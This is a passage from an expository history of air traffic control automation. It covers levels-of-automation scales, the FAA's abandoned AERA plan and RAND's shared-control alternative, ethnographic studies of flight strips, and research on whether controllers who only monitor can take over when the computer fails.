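Critics object that a level number doesn't show who has authority. *Flight to the Future* describes Nadine Sarter and David Woods's distinction between autonomy and authority. A machine is autonomous if it carries out many operations with little input once started. It has authority if people cannot override what it does. On the Airbus A320, for example, software stops pilots from taking the aircraft beyond certain flight limits, and they can override it only by switching off some of the flight control computers. The Boeing 777 has similar protection, but its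 pilots can override the limits. Both systems intervene without the pilots' prior approval, so the ten-level scale would put them close together, even though only the Boeing system leaves final authority with the pilots.

The scale also describes one person and one computer, but a conflict involves more people. B's pilot may refuse to descend because of ice in the clouds below, or the new height may cause trouble in the next sector. A level number does not show who should tell whom, or who must find another solution. It shows even less about who is responsible. A controller who approves a suggestion at level 5 has formally made the decision, but he may have had only a few seconds to look at it, and his legal duties are a separate matter.

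Dekker and Woods's objection to dividing work by a list also applies to scales. TRW's own figures support this objection, because most of the work left to people at level III was interaction that the division of tasks had created.

Defenders of levels have a good answer to part of this criticism. Parasuraman and colleagues agree with their critics that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can require new coordination. They offered their model as a framework for choosing what to automate, and it gives a system four levels instead of one. The National Research Council described its scales as qualitative and did not claim that they rank systems strictly. Level 8 is therefore not twice as automatic as level 4, and averaging the levels of several tasks would be meaningless.

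Levels also gave designers more options. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which describes an experiment on a simulated control task, notes that designers had traditionally given each task to either a person or a machine. Researchers hoped that intermediate levels would keep people involved, so that they would understand the situation better and have less trouble taking over. To test this, researchers needed a way to describe those levels.

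The reply is less convincing about authority. Even four separate levels leave out how much time a controller has to veto an action and who can reverse it once the computer has taken it. A designer still has to answer the questions in the conflict table for each kind of decision to know what a controller can decide in practice.

### The European classes for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a different approach in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Its classes depend partly on how a person and an AI system work together:

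- **Assistance:** the system provides information or supports a person's decision.
- **Cooperation:** the system helps a person achieve his own goal, under a division of tasks set in advance.
- **Collaboration:** the person and the system work towards a shared goal, and can change their strategy and division of tasks as they go.
- **Advanced automation, or autonomy:** the system decides and acts with little or no human supervision.

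In the conflict between A and B, an assistant would suggest the descent and leave the rest to the controller, as at level 4. A cooperative system might carry out the descent if he told it to, then report back. If he mentioned ice at 26,000 feet, a collaborative system could propose turning A instead and offer to handle the change while he dealt with another aircraft.

Collaboration has no clear equivalent among the ten levels, because the computer's share of the work can change during the conversation. This partly answers the criticism about coordination. EASA also directly considers authority, which the person keeps in full under cooperation but only in part under collaboration. But the classes are broader than the ten levels, and two collaborative systems could still differ in what they do when the controller does not answer.

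## Why was the American plan to automate routine control abandoned?

TRW proposed in 1974 that machines do all the work of keeping aircraft apart. By the end of the decade the FAA had a programme with nearly the same aim for en route control, called AERA (originally short for Automated En Route Air Traffic Control). MITRE set out how the system would operate in May 1979 and had documented the first version of its test software by October 1980. *The AERA Concept* (Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis, 1981) described the complete system for the FAA in March 1981.

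One example used to argue for automation was the route from LaGuardia airport in New York to Washington. Jets on this route fly most economically at 24,000 to 26,000 feet, but for years controllers had kept them at 16,000 or 17,000 feet. This kept them below departures from Kennedy airport that were climbing towards the west, and out of the busy sectors above, but they burned 7 to 8 per cent more fuel. If both streams had flown freely, a conflict would have arisen only about 1 per cent of the time, or 3 per cent in busy periods. There was enough airspace, but controllers did not have time to coordinate every flight separately, so they restricted all of them. A computer could check each flight and restrict only the few that needed it.

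### How AERA would have worked

Suppose a pilot at LaGuardia asks to fly at 24,000 feet. AERA would first predict the flight's path as a series of points, each with a position, a height and a time. The FAA's existing computers predicted the route over the ground and some rough times, but not the climb and descent. AERA would calculate these from the aircraft's type and weight and the winds, or receive them from a computer on board.

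The program would then look for conflicts 10 to 30 minutes ahead. It would discard flights that did not come close to the path of the flight being checked, and those that would cross it at a very different time. For the rest, it would calculate whether the aircraft were likely to come too close horizontally and, if so, whether they would be too close in height.

A decision on a doubtful case could wait, because predictions improve as the aircraft approach each other. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis expected the program to predict conflicts reliably up to twenty minutes ahead, and to identify every conflict at least five minutes before the aircraft would be closest.

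If a Kennedy departure was in the Washington flight's way, the program would determine which aircraft had to yield. It would try the preferred change first, such as a lower altitude for the Washington flight, and check the new path against all the others. If that change caused another conflict, the program would try the next option.

The program would attach the chosen change to a point on the aircraft's route. When the aircraft reached that point, the program would check whether the problem still existed. If the Kennedy flight had left late, the program might send nothing. Otherwise it would send the clearance by data link, or read it over the radio in a synthetic voice if the aircraft had no data link. The pilot would press a button to acknowledge the clearance.

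After that, the program would compare the aircraft's radar track with the predicted path. If the aircraft strayed too far, the program could warn the pilot and move other traffic out of the way. A separate program would check every track for an imminent loss of separation, in case the planning failed.

### The controller as manager

The controller would not have to approve any of these steps. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis called him "the manager of AERA", and wrote that he would not be "in the loop" for controlling individual aircraft. He would watch the weather, the demand on his airspace and the state of the system. He would negotiate with pilots who did not like their clearances, and handle emergencies and unusual flights such as aerial refuelling and parachute drops. He would not be responsible for routine separation unless AERA or a pilot alerted him to a problem.

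The controller could still overrule the computer. For example, if it proposed to solve a conflict by changing an aircraft's height and he preferred a turn, he could tell it which aircraft to turn. The computer would calculate the heading, warn him of any fault it found in his plan, and send the instruction. He could also take an aircraft away from the computer and control it himself.

This is closest to level 7 on the ten-level scale, at which the computer acts by itself and informs the person afterwards. The controller could intervene to stop the computer from sending a solution, much as he could with the timed veto of level 6, but he had no duty to check the clearances, so in most cases he would not have known that there was anything to veto.

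Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis recognised that this revived an old worry. They asked whether anyone could effectively monitor a process "in which he or she is not intimately involved". They thought this should not be a major problem, because the controller would still resolve an occasional conflict and review the flow of traffic, and a fallback design would prevent a failure from overloading him. Their answer to the argument of 1951 is weak, because a controller who handled only exceptions would face the hardest conflicts without having followed how they developed.

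The FAA later divided the plan into three phases. AERA 1 would find conflicts and leave the controller to solve them. AERA 2 would also propose solutions, which the controller could accept or reject. In AERA 3, the computer would choose the solution and send it, and people would supervise. In 1985 the FAA planned to have AERA 1 in operation in 1993 and the other two phases by 2000, according to the schedule quoted in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*, Nelson's (2024) memoir of his work on the programme at MITRE.

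### Did the strike cause the plan?

In August 1981 members of the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), the American controllers' union, went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. According to *Back To The Future*, Domogala's article for the international federation of controllers' associations, the government then launched AERA 3, whose success would have allowed it to replace "those pesky and disruptive controllers" with automation.

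The dates do not support this account of the plan's origin, because MITRE had been working on AERA for at least two years before the strike. In the March 1981 description, the computer already sent clearances without anyone's approval, which is the distinguishing feature of what the FAA later called AERA 3. The general idea was older still. In *Cost Comparisons of Advanced Air Traffic Management Systems*, Dreyfuss, Boren and colleagues (1973) concluded that the country should introduce automated control as soon as the technology allowed, because the number of aircraft each controller could handle affected costs more than anything else they examined.

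Saving labour was also a motive before the strike. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis expected the centres' traffic to grow by 62 per cent between 1978 and 1990, which would require about 60 per cent more staff if nothing changed. They increased the centres' 1979 running cost of $375 million by 60 per cent to allow for the traffic, then assumed that AERA would let each controller do twice as much. This gave a saving of $300 million a year. They also expected airlines to save $250 million a year by using 3 per cent less fuel, a figure they admitted needed refining.

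They also hoped automation would reduce mistakes. Controllers' errors caused aircraft to come closer than the required separation about 1.5 times a day. In a sample of 297 such cases, about 55 per cent came from failures of coordination, attention, communication or judgement. These figures were a good reason to seek help from computers, but they could not show how many errors of its own an automatic system would make, because people had made all the decisions in those cases.

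The strike probably made automation more attractive to politicians and officials, but the engineers had already designed it. According to *Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System*, the system kept running with far fewer people only because the FAA restricted traffic. Some observers saw an opportunity to make control less labour-intensive and less vulnerable to "the actions of any specific group within the work force". Five months after the strike, the FAA published its National Airspace System Plan to modernise the whole system, and AERA had a prominent place in it.

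### RAND's alternative

The FAA had also asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to study the future of air traffic control. RAND had published the favourable 1973 study, but its new report, *Scenarios for evolution of air traffic control* (Wesson, 1981), opposed the plan. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reprinted the report's conclusions in its *Review of the FAA 1982 National Airspace System Plan* (1982).

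Wesson doubted that anyone could soon build a system that handled unusual events, remained stable as the traffic changed and almost never failed. People would therefore have to take over at times, and there was no conclusive evidence that they could. This problem would get worse the better AERA worked, because its managers might become more complacent and question it less often.

He also disputed the savings. AERA might double what each controller could handle, he thought, but only in the simplest sectors, and the bottlenecks were elsewhere. The number of controllers might almost double before AERA was ready. Airlines could save some of the fuel much sooner if the FAA relaxed its restrictions. The plan also left little room for mistakes, because if it failed, the country would have waited years and still have the old system.

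The alternative, which RAND called shared control, used the same technical parts but fitted them together differently. The parts were a data link, planning software, software to carry out the plan, and programs to monitor the aircraft.

| | AERA | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Routine separation | Computer | Computer has primary responsibility at the lowest level |
| Deciding which tasks the computer does | Mostly the designers, though the controller can step in | The controller, as the traffic changes |
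| The controller's usual work | Managing the system and handling exceptions | Assessing the traffic, and starting and adjusting the computer's aids |
| Introduction | One integrated system, possibly after some partial versions | One aid at a time, each useful without the others |

The proposal for shared control therefore still allowed computers to keep aircraft separated. A controller might, for example, let the computer space out a line of arrivals while he rerouted other flights around a storm, and then take the arrivals back when the runway changed. He would know what the computer was doing because he had given it the task. This resembles the adaptable automation that other researchers later recommended.

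OTA observed that RAND's proposal would end up with nearly as much automation as the FAA's, but might not raise productivity as much. The controller's attention would still limit how many aircraft a sector could take. RAND also did better at identifying risks in AERA than at showing that shared control would avoid them. No one had tested either system with real traffic.

### The FAA's reply

According to OTA, the FAA did not think the gradual improvements that shared control required were possible, and it expected an automated system to be more reliable than one in which people took an active part. The FAA also argued that, beyond a certain point, it was unsound to back up a machine with a less reliable person.

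The second answer is only partly right, because a backup can be useful even if it is less reliable than the main system. Suppose that the computer misses one dangerous conflict in 10,000 and a controller misses one in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one conflict in a million. This holds only if the controller is following the traffic. If AERA has left him with nothing to follow, he may miss most of the conflicts that the computer misses and so add little safety. The FAA and RAND therefore agreed that a passive controller is a poor backup, but the FAA concluded that the backup should be automatic, while RAND concluded that the controller should have an active role.

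*Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System* concluded from the FAA's position that the only possible backup for an automated system might be another automated system. Controllers can return to manual methods when a computer fails only if the traffic is light enough for them to manage, and an automated system might handle more aircraft than they could. Safety would depend increasingly on the designers and less on people who noticed and corrected problems as they arose. The chapter did not reject AERA on these grounds, but it warned that the design would have to hold the controller's attention and give him enough information to act promptly.

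At a meeting of technical experts that OTA held in March 1982, Robert Simpson of MIT argued that the computer should present decisions and a person should make every one of them. Otherwise, he said, "the machine is controlling, and the controller is trying to keep up". RAND, by contrast, was willing to leave routine separation to the machine.

Others at the meeting questioned the promised staff savings. W. W. Buchanan, an engineering consultant, asked whether the FAA had counted the people it would need to maintain so much new automation. James Burrows, who directed a government institute for computer technology, wondered whether the claims about controllers' workload were supported by experiments or were "just faith statements".

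After such criticism, AERA gradually changed from the automatic system that engineers had first imagined into a looser collection of aids, although AERA 3 remained the last step in the plan.

### The computers that AERA needed

The old IBM 9020 computers did not have the capacity for AERA. The FAA planned to move the existing software to new "host" computers first, and then to replace both the software and the controllers' displays. The second, much larger step became the Advanced Automation System (AAS), which would serve both en route and terminal control and run the AERA programs. In January 1982 the FAA estimated that replacing the en route computers and software would cost $1.39 billion, and expected to have the full system by 1992.

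Some of the experts OTA consulted thought the plan was unrealistic. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, said it was "dripping with technical risk all over". He doubted the FAA had allowed enough resources for the software that about a third of the projects seemed to need. He also said that "if anything slips, the whole thing slips", because each part depended on others, and he saw no plan for delays.

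The FAA had expected to finish the first part of the plan, installing the host computers, by 1986, but according to Nelson it finished in 1989. Meanwhile, IBM and Hughes competed to design the AAS, and IBM won the contract to develop it. Nelson worked on MITRE's analysis of the system's costs and benefits. He recalls that his team's own cost estimate in 1987, which allowed for the usual risks of large projects, was well above the FAA's. By 1994, he writes, the FAA's figure had risen to almost exactly the team's estimate.

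The AAS ended as a single programme that year. Nelson writes that Congress cancelled it, apparently because of rising costs. Work continued in separate projects for en route centres, terminals and communications, but AERA 3 was left without the computers it was meant to run on.

### Weighing the explanations

Nelson mainly blames management. MITRE's engineers had helped integrate SAGE and the first en route computers, but under the contracts of the 1980s they could only evaluate the companies' proposals for the AAS. Many people thought the best design would have combined parts of both proposals, but MITRE could no longer do this. Nelson also thinks the FAA and Congress should have expected the cost to grow, since this is common in large projects.

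His account is useful because he worked on the figures, but he opposed the decision and was recalling it thirty years later. He no longer has the exact results of the cost analysis. Someone at the FAA or IBM might well remember MITRE's part differently.

Many of his colleagues gave another explanation, that the FAA had tried to change too much at once. Nelson rejects this, arguing that the parts of such a system have to work together, so somebody has to coordinate their development. That is true, but Ware's point about delays still stands. When the AAS ended, every AERA function that needed its computers was left without them. RAND had warned of this in 1981 and had therefore recommended aids that the FAA could introduce separately.

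The later, smaller projects were slow too. When Nelson retired in 2011, the FAA was still modernising the en route system, nearly two decades after it had planned to finish. Splitting the work may have limited how much a single cancellation could stop, but the software was still hard to build.

The missing staff savings help to explain why a costly programme had too little support. The FAA had promised to reduce its own costs, and Nelson reports that the analysis found no such reduction. There were two main reasons:

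- Each controller's position would have three large screens and its own processors in place of one main display and a board of paper strips, so maintenance would cost more.
- The FAA wanted to merge about 180 terminal facilities into some 23 large centres. This might reduce the number of staff, but controllers' pay depended on how much traffic their facility handled, so those who remained would earn more.

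Nelson's team still found that the benefits outweighed the costs, because AERA would let airlines fly more efficient routes. But the FAA would pay for the system, while the airlines would receive most of the benefit. In the 1981 estimate, gains in controller productivity had accounted for more than half of the annual savings. Without those gains, Congress had to justify a growing public expense mainly by the fuel that private companies would save.

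This finding concerned the new computers and the merging of facilities, which would come first. The largest reduction in controllers' work depended on the final phase, AERA 3, which the FAA had not yet built and which might still have saved labour. But the FAA would have had to pay for a long time before it could learn whether the saving was real.

Of the possible explanations, the unsettled role of the controller has the least direct evidence. RAND's objections were serious, and the FAA never answered them with an experiment in a working control centre. Nelson and his colleagues discussed AERA 3 with a team of controllers, and he believes they had some success in persuading the controllers that supervising the computer would be better than making rapid decisions all day. Nothing in his account suggests that doubts about this role led Congress to act.

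AERA 3 most likely ended because the computer programme it depended on became too expensive and fell too far behind schedule, at a time when the promised savings in the FAA's own budget had disappeared. Poor management and difficult software both added to the cost, but Nelson's memoir does not give enough detail to show how much each contributed. The cancellation is weak evidence about whether a computer can safely separate aircraft, because it came before AERA 3 had controlled any traffic. Engineers later returned to that question with other software.

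### The part that survived

By 2011, the only AERA function that Nelson knew to be in use was a version of the flight plan probe, which checks planned paths for conflicts. It reached controllers as the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET). Unlike the conflict alert of the 1970s, URET uses flight plans as well as radar tracks, and it predicts conflicts up to about twenty minutes ahead. Controllers can also use it to check whether a change would cause a conflict before instructing the pilot.

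In the four-stage model, URET automates much of the analysis of information but leaves the decision and the action to the controller. If the controller ignores a predicted conflict, the computer does not send a clearance itself. URET therefore cannot provide the savings that depended on taking controllers out of routine decisions. However, the controller stays involved in the traffic, and the FAA could use URET without the rest of AERA.

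Both sides of the argument in 1981 had allowed for something like this. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis suggested an early, partial version of AERA that would predict conflicts and work out solutions while the controller kept "final authority to issue clearances". They saw it as a step towards the full system, whereas RAND wrote that a planning aid could come first and stand on its own. With such an aid, a controller who receives a request for 24,000 feet from a LaGuardia flight can check whether a Kennedy departure is in the way, and refuse the request only if it is.

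## What did studies inside control rooms find that the plans had missed?

In the early 1990s, sociologists from Lancaster University watched British en route controllers at work and came to doubt that a list of separate tasks, like TRW's, could describe the job. They used ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time with a group and observes in detail how its members work.

The sociologists worked with software engineers at the same university who were designing an electronic display for flight strips. Sommerville, Bentley and colleagues (1994) give the engineers' account in *Cooperative Systems Design*. Both groups began by spending time in the control centre. For about three months after that, the sociologists observed while the engineers programmed. The engineers then questioned the sociologists at regular meetings and sent them back to the control room to find out more.

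British controllers had disliked earlier experiments with strips on screens. The Lancaster group thought the designers had built aids for one person, although a team did the work. *Artifact as an Audit Trail*, a university summary of the fieldwork, describes a team of two controllers, two assistants and a chief, who sat close enough to see and overhear one another.

### What handling a strip does

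Suppose a flight is due to enter a British sector. Forty minutes before it arrives, a printer produces its strip, and an assistant puts the strip in a holder whose colour shows the flight's direction. He has to read the strip to choose the colour, so he may notice that a flight number he knows is going to the wrong airport, or that the arrival time is impossible for that type of aircraft. He corrects the mistake or points it out to the controller.

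The controller then slides the strip into a rack, among the strips for the point the flight will pass. He has to look at the others to find the right place. One of them shows an aircraft at 20,000 feet, due over the same point a minute later, so he knows well in advance that he cannot let the new flight climb straight away.

Once the other aircraft has passed, the controller tells the pilot to climb to 22,000 feet and writes an upward arrow and "220" on the strip. When the pilot acknowledges the instruction, he crosses out the old height. When the aircraft reaches the new height, he ticks it. *Faltering from ethnography to design by Bentley, Hughes, et al* (2020), an issue of the newsletter 1992 about the Lancaster papers, describes these marks.

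A colleague can see from the marks on the strip whether the controller has given the instruction, whether the pilot has accepted it and whether the aircraft has finished climbing. If she knows of another flight nearby at 22,000 feet, she can speak up at once. Nobody has to ask her to check, because the strip is in front of the whole team. A chief walking past can also see when a junior controller is getting into difficulty and help him.

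The design rule that engineers had drawn from the Fitts list assigns repetitive work, such as sorting strips, to the computer. Sommerville and colleagues concluded that the computer should not sort the strips, because controllers build their mental picture of the traffic partly by placing the strips themselves.

### How controllers direct each other's attention

In *Is Paper Safer?*, Mackay (1999) described similar habits in France. For four months, including nights and weekends, she and her colleagues followed a team of ten qualified controllers and five students at Athis-Mons, the en route centre near Paris. The researchers made timed notes on more than 100 hours of work, recorded almost 50 of those hours on video, and checked their interpretations by showing controllers edited clips.

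At Athis-Mons, a radar controller spoke to the pilots while a planning controller beside him received new flights and coordinated with other sectors. When a strip arrived that might cause him trouble, she used its position to show how urgent it was. She kept it on her own side if it could wait, and moved it to the edge of his vision if he would need it soon. If it was urgent, she put it on top of the strips he was working on, though he could still finish what he was doing first. Advocates of human-machine teaming later asked for computers that could direct attention this flexibly.

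Controllers slid a strip sideways in its holder to mark a conflict or remind themselves to do something. They put the strips of two conflicting aircraft side by side. When they divided a group of sectors between two positions, whoever picked up a strip became responsible for that aircraft, and everyone nearby could see who it was. A relief controller rarely needed more than a minute with the strips and the radar before directing traffic, though the person he replaced stayed nearby for about five minutes in case of trouble.

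Much of this work also depended on what controllers heard. When planning controllers spoke on the telephone, they spoke partly for the benefit of the radar controller, who was listening. Team members who seemed to be off duty and chatting would break off mid-sentence to answer a telephone or deal with a problem at a nearby position.

Mackay defended paper, even though the French national centre for air traffic research had sponsored her study to find out how to help controllers move to computers. But she spent most of her time with a single team, in a country where controllers managed themselves and protected one another, and she acknowledged that the safety benefits she described were largely unmeasured.

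### A check that nobody had listed

When British assistants put each strip in a coloured holder, they also read it and could notice a wrong destination. A task list would include only the choice of holder, which a computer can make perfectly because the colour depends only on the aircraft's heading. A designer who automated the job from that list would also remove the check, since nobody would have to read the strip at that point. A wrong destination might then reach the controller unnoticed.

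The National Research Council classed electronic strips as only a first step towards automation, well below tools that help make decisions. A computer that colours and sorts strips has no authority over any aircraft, but it can make a wrong decision more likely by removing a step where somebody would have caught a mistake.

Even new furniture can have a similar effect. In 1950, Fitts and colleagues heard that new strip boards kept assistants from learning the job by watching.

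Hughes, Randall and Shapiro (1992), in *From ethnographic record to system design*, warned that engineers might overlook such features of cooperative work. The sociologists were less helpful about what to build. When the engineers asked them which requirements were critical, they answered that the work was a whole and that its activities could not be judged separately. Sommerville and colleagues accepted this in principle, but pointed out that building a computer system requires deciding what to leave out.

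Their prototype was a practical compromise. The computer gave each strip a coloured border, checked the flight's details for inconsistencies and made room for the strip on the screen, but the assistant still had to hand the strip over and the controller still had to move it into place. The engineers also refused to let controllers customise the display, because colleagues needed to read one another's strips at a glance.

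Controllers generally liked the prototype, but they tried it without a radar simulator. They also found major defects that the sociologist had missed when he stood in for a controller. He had learned from long observation how the team worked together, but not all the technical details of controlling traffic.

The Lancaster group explained well how automation could remove a check, and gave examples of mistakes that assistants caught. But they didn't know how often people caught such mistakes, or how many the computer's own checks would have caught instead, so they couldn't show how much safety depended on that check.

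### Controllers without strips

According to the newsletter's account of the Lancaster research, controllers could work without radar but not without strips. Albright, Truitt and colleagues tested the claim about strips in *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips* (1996). They asked twenty controllers at the Atlanta en route centre to handle simulated traffic in a busy high-altitude sector that they knew. Each worked one 25-minute session with strips and another with only a notepad. In both, they could call up a flight plan on a small computer screen.

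| Average per session | With strips | Without strips |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent watching the radar | 14.2 minutes | 19.0 minutes |
| Flight plans called up on the computer | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| Time taken to grant a pilot's request | 24 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Conflict alerts | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Actions still to be done at the end | 18.9 | 17.0 |

Only the first three differences were statistically significant. An expert who watched the sessions rated the controllers' performance about equally, and the controllers reported no significant difference in workload. Eleven of the twenty preferred to work without strips, most often because they found strips cumbersome. Only one said controllers could not do without strips if the right information appeared on the radar screen.

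Controllers probably answer pilots more slowly because they have to look up one flight plan at a time instead of glancing at a row of strips. In eleven seconds, an aircraft at 480 knots flies about one and a half nautical miles. The delay matters little if the pilot wants a height with smoother air or a shorter route, but it could matter more in an emergency.

Albright and colleagues also describe a 1993 experiment in which instructors at the FAA's training academy could read a shortened strip for each flight but could not write on it or move it. They remembered flights as well as instructors who used strips normally, and they granted more of the pilots' requests and did so sooner. The time saved by not writing seems to have helped them at least as much as writing would have, even though psychologists have long known that people remember what they do themselves better than what someone does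 for them. Mackay's observations are partly consistent with this, because the Paris controllers wrote less when traffic became complex, although they kept touching the strips.

These experiments weaken the claim that controllers need to handle strips to remember the traffic, but they provide much less evidence about teamwork. The Atlanta controllers worked without the second controller who would normally have helped with the strips, so no colleague could read a strip, move it or notice a mistake on it. The expert rated how well they carried out the required coordination, and this was by far their weakest area. Removing the strips made little difference, as fifteen of the twenty fell short of satisfactory with them and fourteen without.

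Francis Durso and Carol Manning, who worked on the Atlanta experiment, later helped record how controllers used strips with real traffic. Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2004), in *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic*, found that strip use was similar in many situations, but some uses varied with altitude, staffing and how closely a team cooperated. A result from one high-altitude sector with one controller may therefore not apply to a crowded sector with two.

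### Centres that gave up paper

Mackay also visited seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands, spending between a few hours and two days in each. One was Maastricht, where EUROCONTROL had removed paper strips from the simplest sectors. Her host said controllers now used electronic ones. In two days, she saw only one person use them, a student taking his qualification test. The others explained that the electronic strips arranged themselves, "making them useless".

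This fits the Lancaster group's advice against automatic sorting. But the Maastricht controllers managed without paper strips, using a radar display that showed more information and writing notes on pads made from the backs of old strips. Their traffic was also easier to follow. An aircraft stayed in one of their sectors for two to five minutes, compared with an average of 25 minutes or more in Paris, so they had much less need to plan ahead.

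At the Amsterdam approach centre, another host told Mackay that controllers never wrote on strips any more, but 80 per cent of the roughly fifty used strips he gave her had writing on them. Controllers there also stuck notes to the radar. Colleagues can read standard marks on a strip more easily than private notes, so a system meant to replace paper could make the team's plans harder to see.

Other evidence is more favourable to electronic strips. Berndtsson and Normark (1999), in *The Coordinative Functions of Flight Strips*, studied the Copenhagen centre, where controllers coordinated through paper strips, a flight plan database and closed-circuit television. They concluded that further computerisation could succeed if it preserved the ways these tools helped controllers coordinate. According to *Designing Electronic Flight Strips for Air Traffic Control*, Oslo's Gardermoen airport has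 used electronic strips, with only minor changes, since it opened to airline traffic in the late 1990s. Long use at a busy airport is good evidence that controllers can work safely without paper, though it does not show which checks they lost or replaced.

Paper strips also have drawbacks. A Paris student once put a strip in his pocket while he was busy and then could not find it. More importantly, a computer cannot use a height that a controller has written only on paper, which makes its conflict warnings less accurate. French engineers wanted controllers to enter these heights into the computer, but controllers objected to typing that did not help them control the traffic. Mackay proposed keeping the paper strips and making the controller's usual marks on them also serve as input to the computer.

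### Repairing the tools

For *Dead Reckoning*, Vaughan (2021) followed American controllers over a much longer period. She studied four facilities in New England that passed aircraft to one another: two towers, a radar approach facility and an en route centre. She observed and interviewed controllers from March 2000 to June 2001, then returned in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, and again in autumn 2017.

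Much of the equipment Diane Vaughan saw in 2000 dated from the 1960s. At the smallest tower, controllers had taped together the foot pedals that connected their microphones, she recalls in *Q&A with Diane Vaughan, Author of Dead Reckoning* (Au, 2022). New equipment and rules also needed adjustment, because the FAA issued them nationally but every facility had different airspace. Controllers told her they always asked, "How can we make this work here?" Some of their unofficial solutions worked so well that they became formal rules. In Paris, one controller claimed that following every official rule exactly could cut traffic by half or more. This is only one person's estimate, but it suggests that the written procedures left out much of the work.

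Controllers also improvised on a much larger scale. On September 11, 2001, they landed 4,395 aircraft in about two and a quarter hours without incident, including many flights they had never handled before. One controller credited routine, telling Vaughan that "if we have to improvise, we improvise from the base".

In 2004 the FAA moved the approach controllers for Boston and for Manchester, New Hampshire, into one new building with automated equipment. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, describes what followed. The controllers were used to small, dark rooms where they sat elbow to elbow. The new room was large and bright, and the new equipment made each workstation wider and deeper, so they could no longer hear one another easily. Supervisors sat inside a ring of desks with only three openings and could not reach their controllers quickly. One controller compared the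 move to going "from a shoe box to an airplane hangar". The planners had spent years on the building but had not allowed for controllers overhearing one another, which had never been anyone's assigned task.

Managers, union representatives and controllers from both facilities formed a group to fix the design. With help from FAA architects, they split the ring into two smaller ones with four exits each. They also divided the airspace so that controllers from the two facilities shared some sectors and kept others separate, and tied pay to the difficulty of the traffic each person could handle. Senior controllers spent years teaching everyone a common way of working.

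Vaughan's account of the 2004 move probably depends a good deal on people's memories, because she was not doing fieldwork there at the time. She chose to study air traffic control because it mostly goes right, which makes it a poor place to learn how often such repairs fail.

The Boston group was using a legal right to take part in designing and introducing changes to controllers' equipment and organisation. The Clinton administration had given controllers this right in the 1990s, after several public failures of new FAA technology. In Boston they used it only after the room had been built with the planners' mistakes in it. The arrangement they worked out later became a model for other buildings that combined large and small facilities.

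## Can a controller who only watches take over when the computer fails?

The controllers in Boston could fix a badly planned room because they directed traffic in it every day and soon noticed what was wrong. Under AERA, the automatic en route system the FAA planned around 1980, a controller would mostly have watched a computer direct the traffic, but would still have had to take over if it failed. The psychologists of 1951 doubted that anyone could do this well, but they had no experiments with controllers to support their view.

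### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known version of this doubt is *Ironies of Automation* by Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where computers did the normal work and operators dealt with whatever went wrong. She argued that automation could make designers' problems with operators worse instead of removing them.

She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates every task he can and leaves them the ones he cannot work out how to automate. The operators get an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support. They usually have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

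Taking over requires skill, and people lose skills they do not use. Experienced plant operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge reasoned that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may control the process like a beginner. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, and so needs more skill than usual.

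An operator who takes over also has to understand how the plant behaves. People learn this by acting and seeing the results, and they remember little of what they are taught in a classroom unless they also practice it. Many of the people watching automated plants in the early 1980s had once run them by hand. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have.

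Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing when he takes over. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once after a failure can't do this, so he decides with very little information.

A controller could stay ready to take over by following the process closely all the time, but Bainbridge thought this was impossible. She cited Mackworth's clock experiments as proof that nobody can watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. This overstates his results, because his participants got worse after half an hour but still noticed most of the signals. An alarm could alert the controller to problems, but somebody would have to notice if it failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention either, because people can write down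 numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's last premise is that even a fully alert operator cannot check the computer's decisions, because the computer makes them faster than he can and takes more factors into account. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the designer installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why anyone should trust the operator's judgement over the computer's. She concluded that the operator "has been given an impossible task".

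Fitts and colleagues had already described boredom, lost skill and the need to know the recent traffic. Bainbridge's most important addition is the point about checking, because breaks and alarms can help a bored monitor but cannot make him calculate as fast as a computer. She also saw that the more reliable a system is, the less practice its operator gets at stepping in, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

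Her argument does not fully apply to air traffic control. Controllers need less of the fine timing that operators lose. A controller can also see two aircraft getting close without repeating the computer's calculations, but by then he may have only a minute or two to act.

### What controllers know when they only watch

*Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999) reports the most direct test of this, an FAA experiment with sixteen controllers from twelve en route centres. The controllers worked in an invented sector that was easy to learn. In two of the four half-hour sessions, they directed the traffic as usual. In the other two, they watched aircraft that stayed apart without their help. An aircraft entered the sector about once a minute in the busy sessions and once every two minutes in the quieter ones.

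During each session, an experimenter telephoned the controller six times with a question, such as which of two aircraft was higher. The controllers could look at the screen, so the experimenters measured how long they took to answer. When controllers were only watching busy traffic, they took about twice as long to answer questions about the present situation as in any of the other three conditions. They picked up the telephone sooner than when they were directing the same amount of traffic, so being busy doesn't explain their slower answers.

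Afterwards, the controllers had to match the aircraft on a frozen screen with their labels, and they got fewer right if they had only been watching. But they believed they had followed the traffic equally well in both roles. This is the most worrying result, because a controller who doesn't realise he has lost track of the traffic has no reason to ask for help.

Participants showed no difference between conditions in how quickly they answered questions about the future, such as which aircraft would reach a certain point first. This weakens the argument, since a controller who takes over needs to predict conflicts. The statistical analysis of the telephone questions also appears to treat the 48 answers in each condition as coming from 48 people instead of sixteen, which would make the difference look more certain than it was. The study also included no failure, so nobody had to take over.

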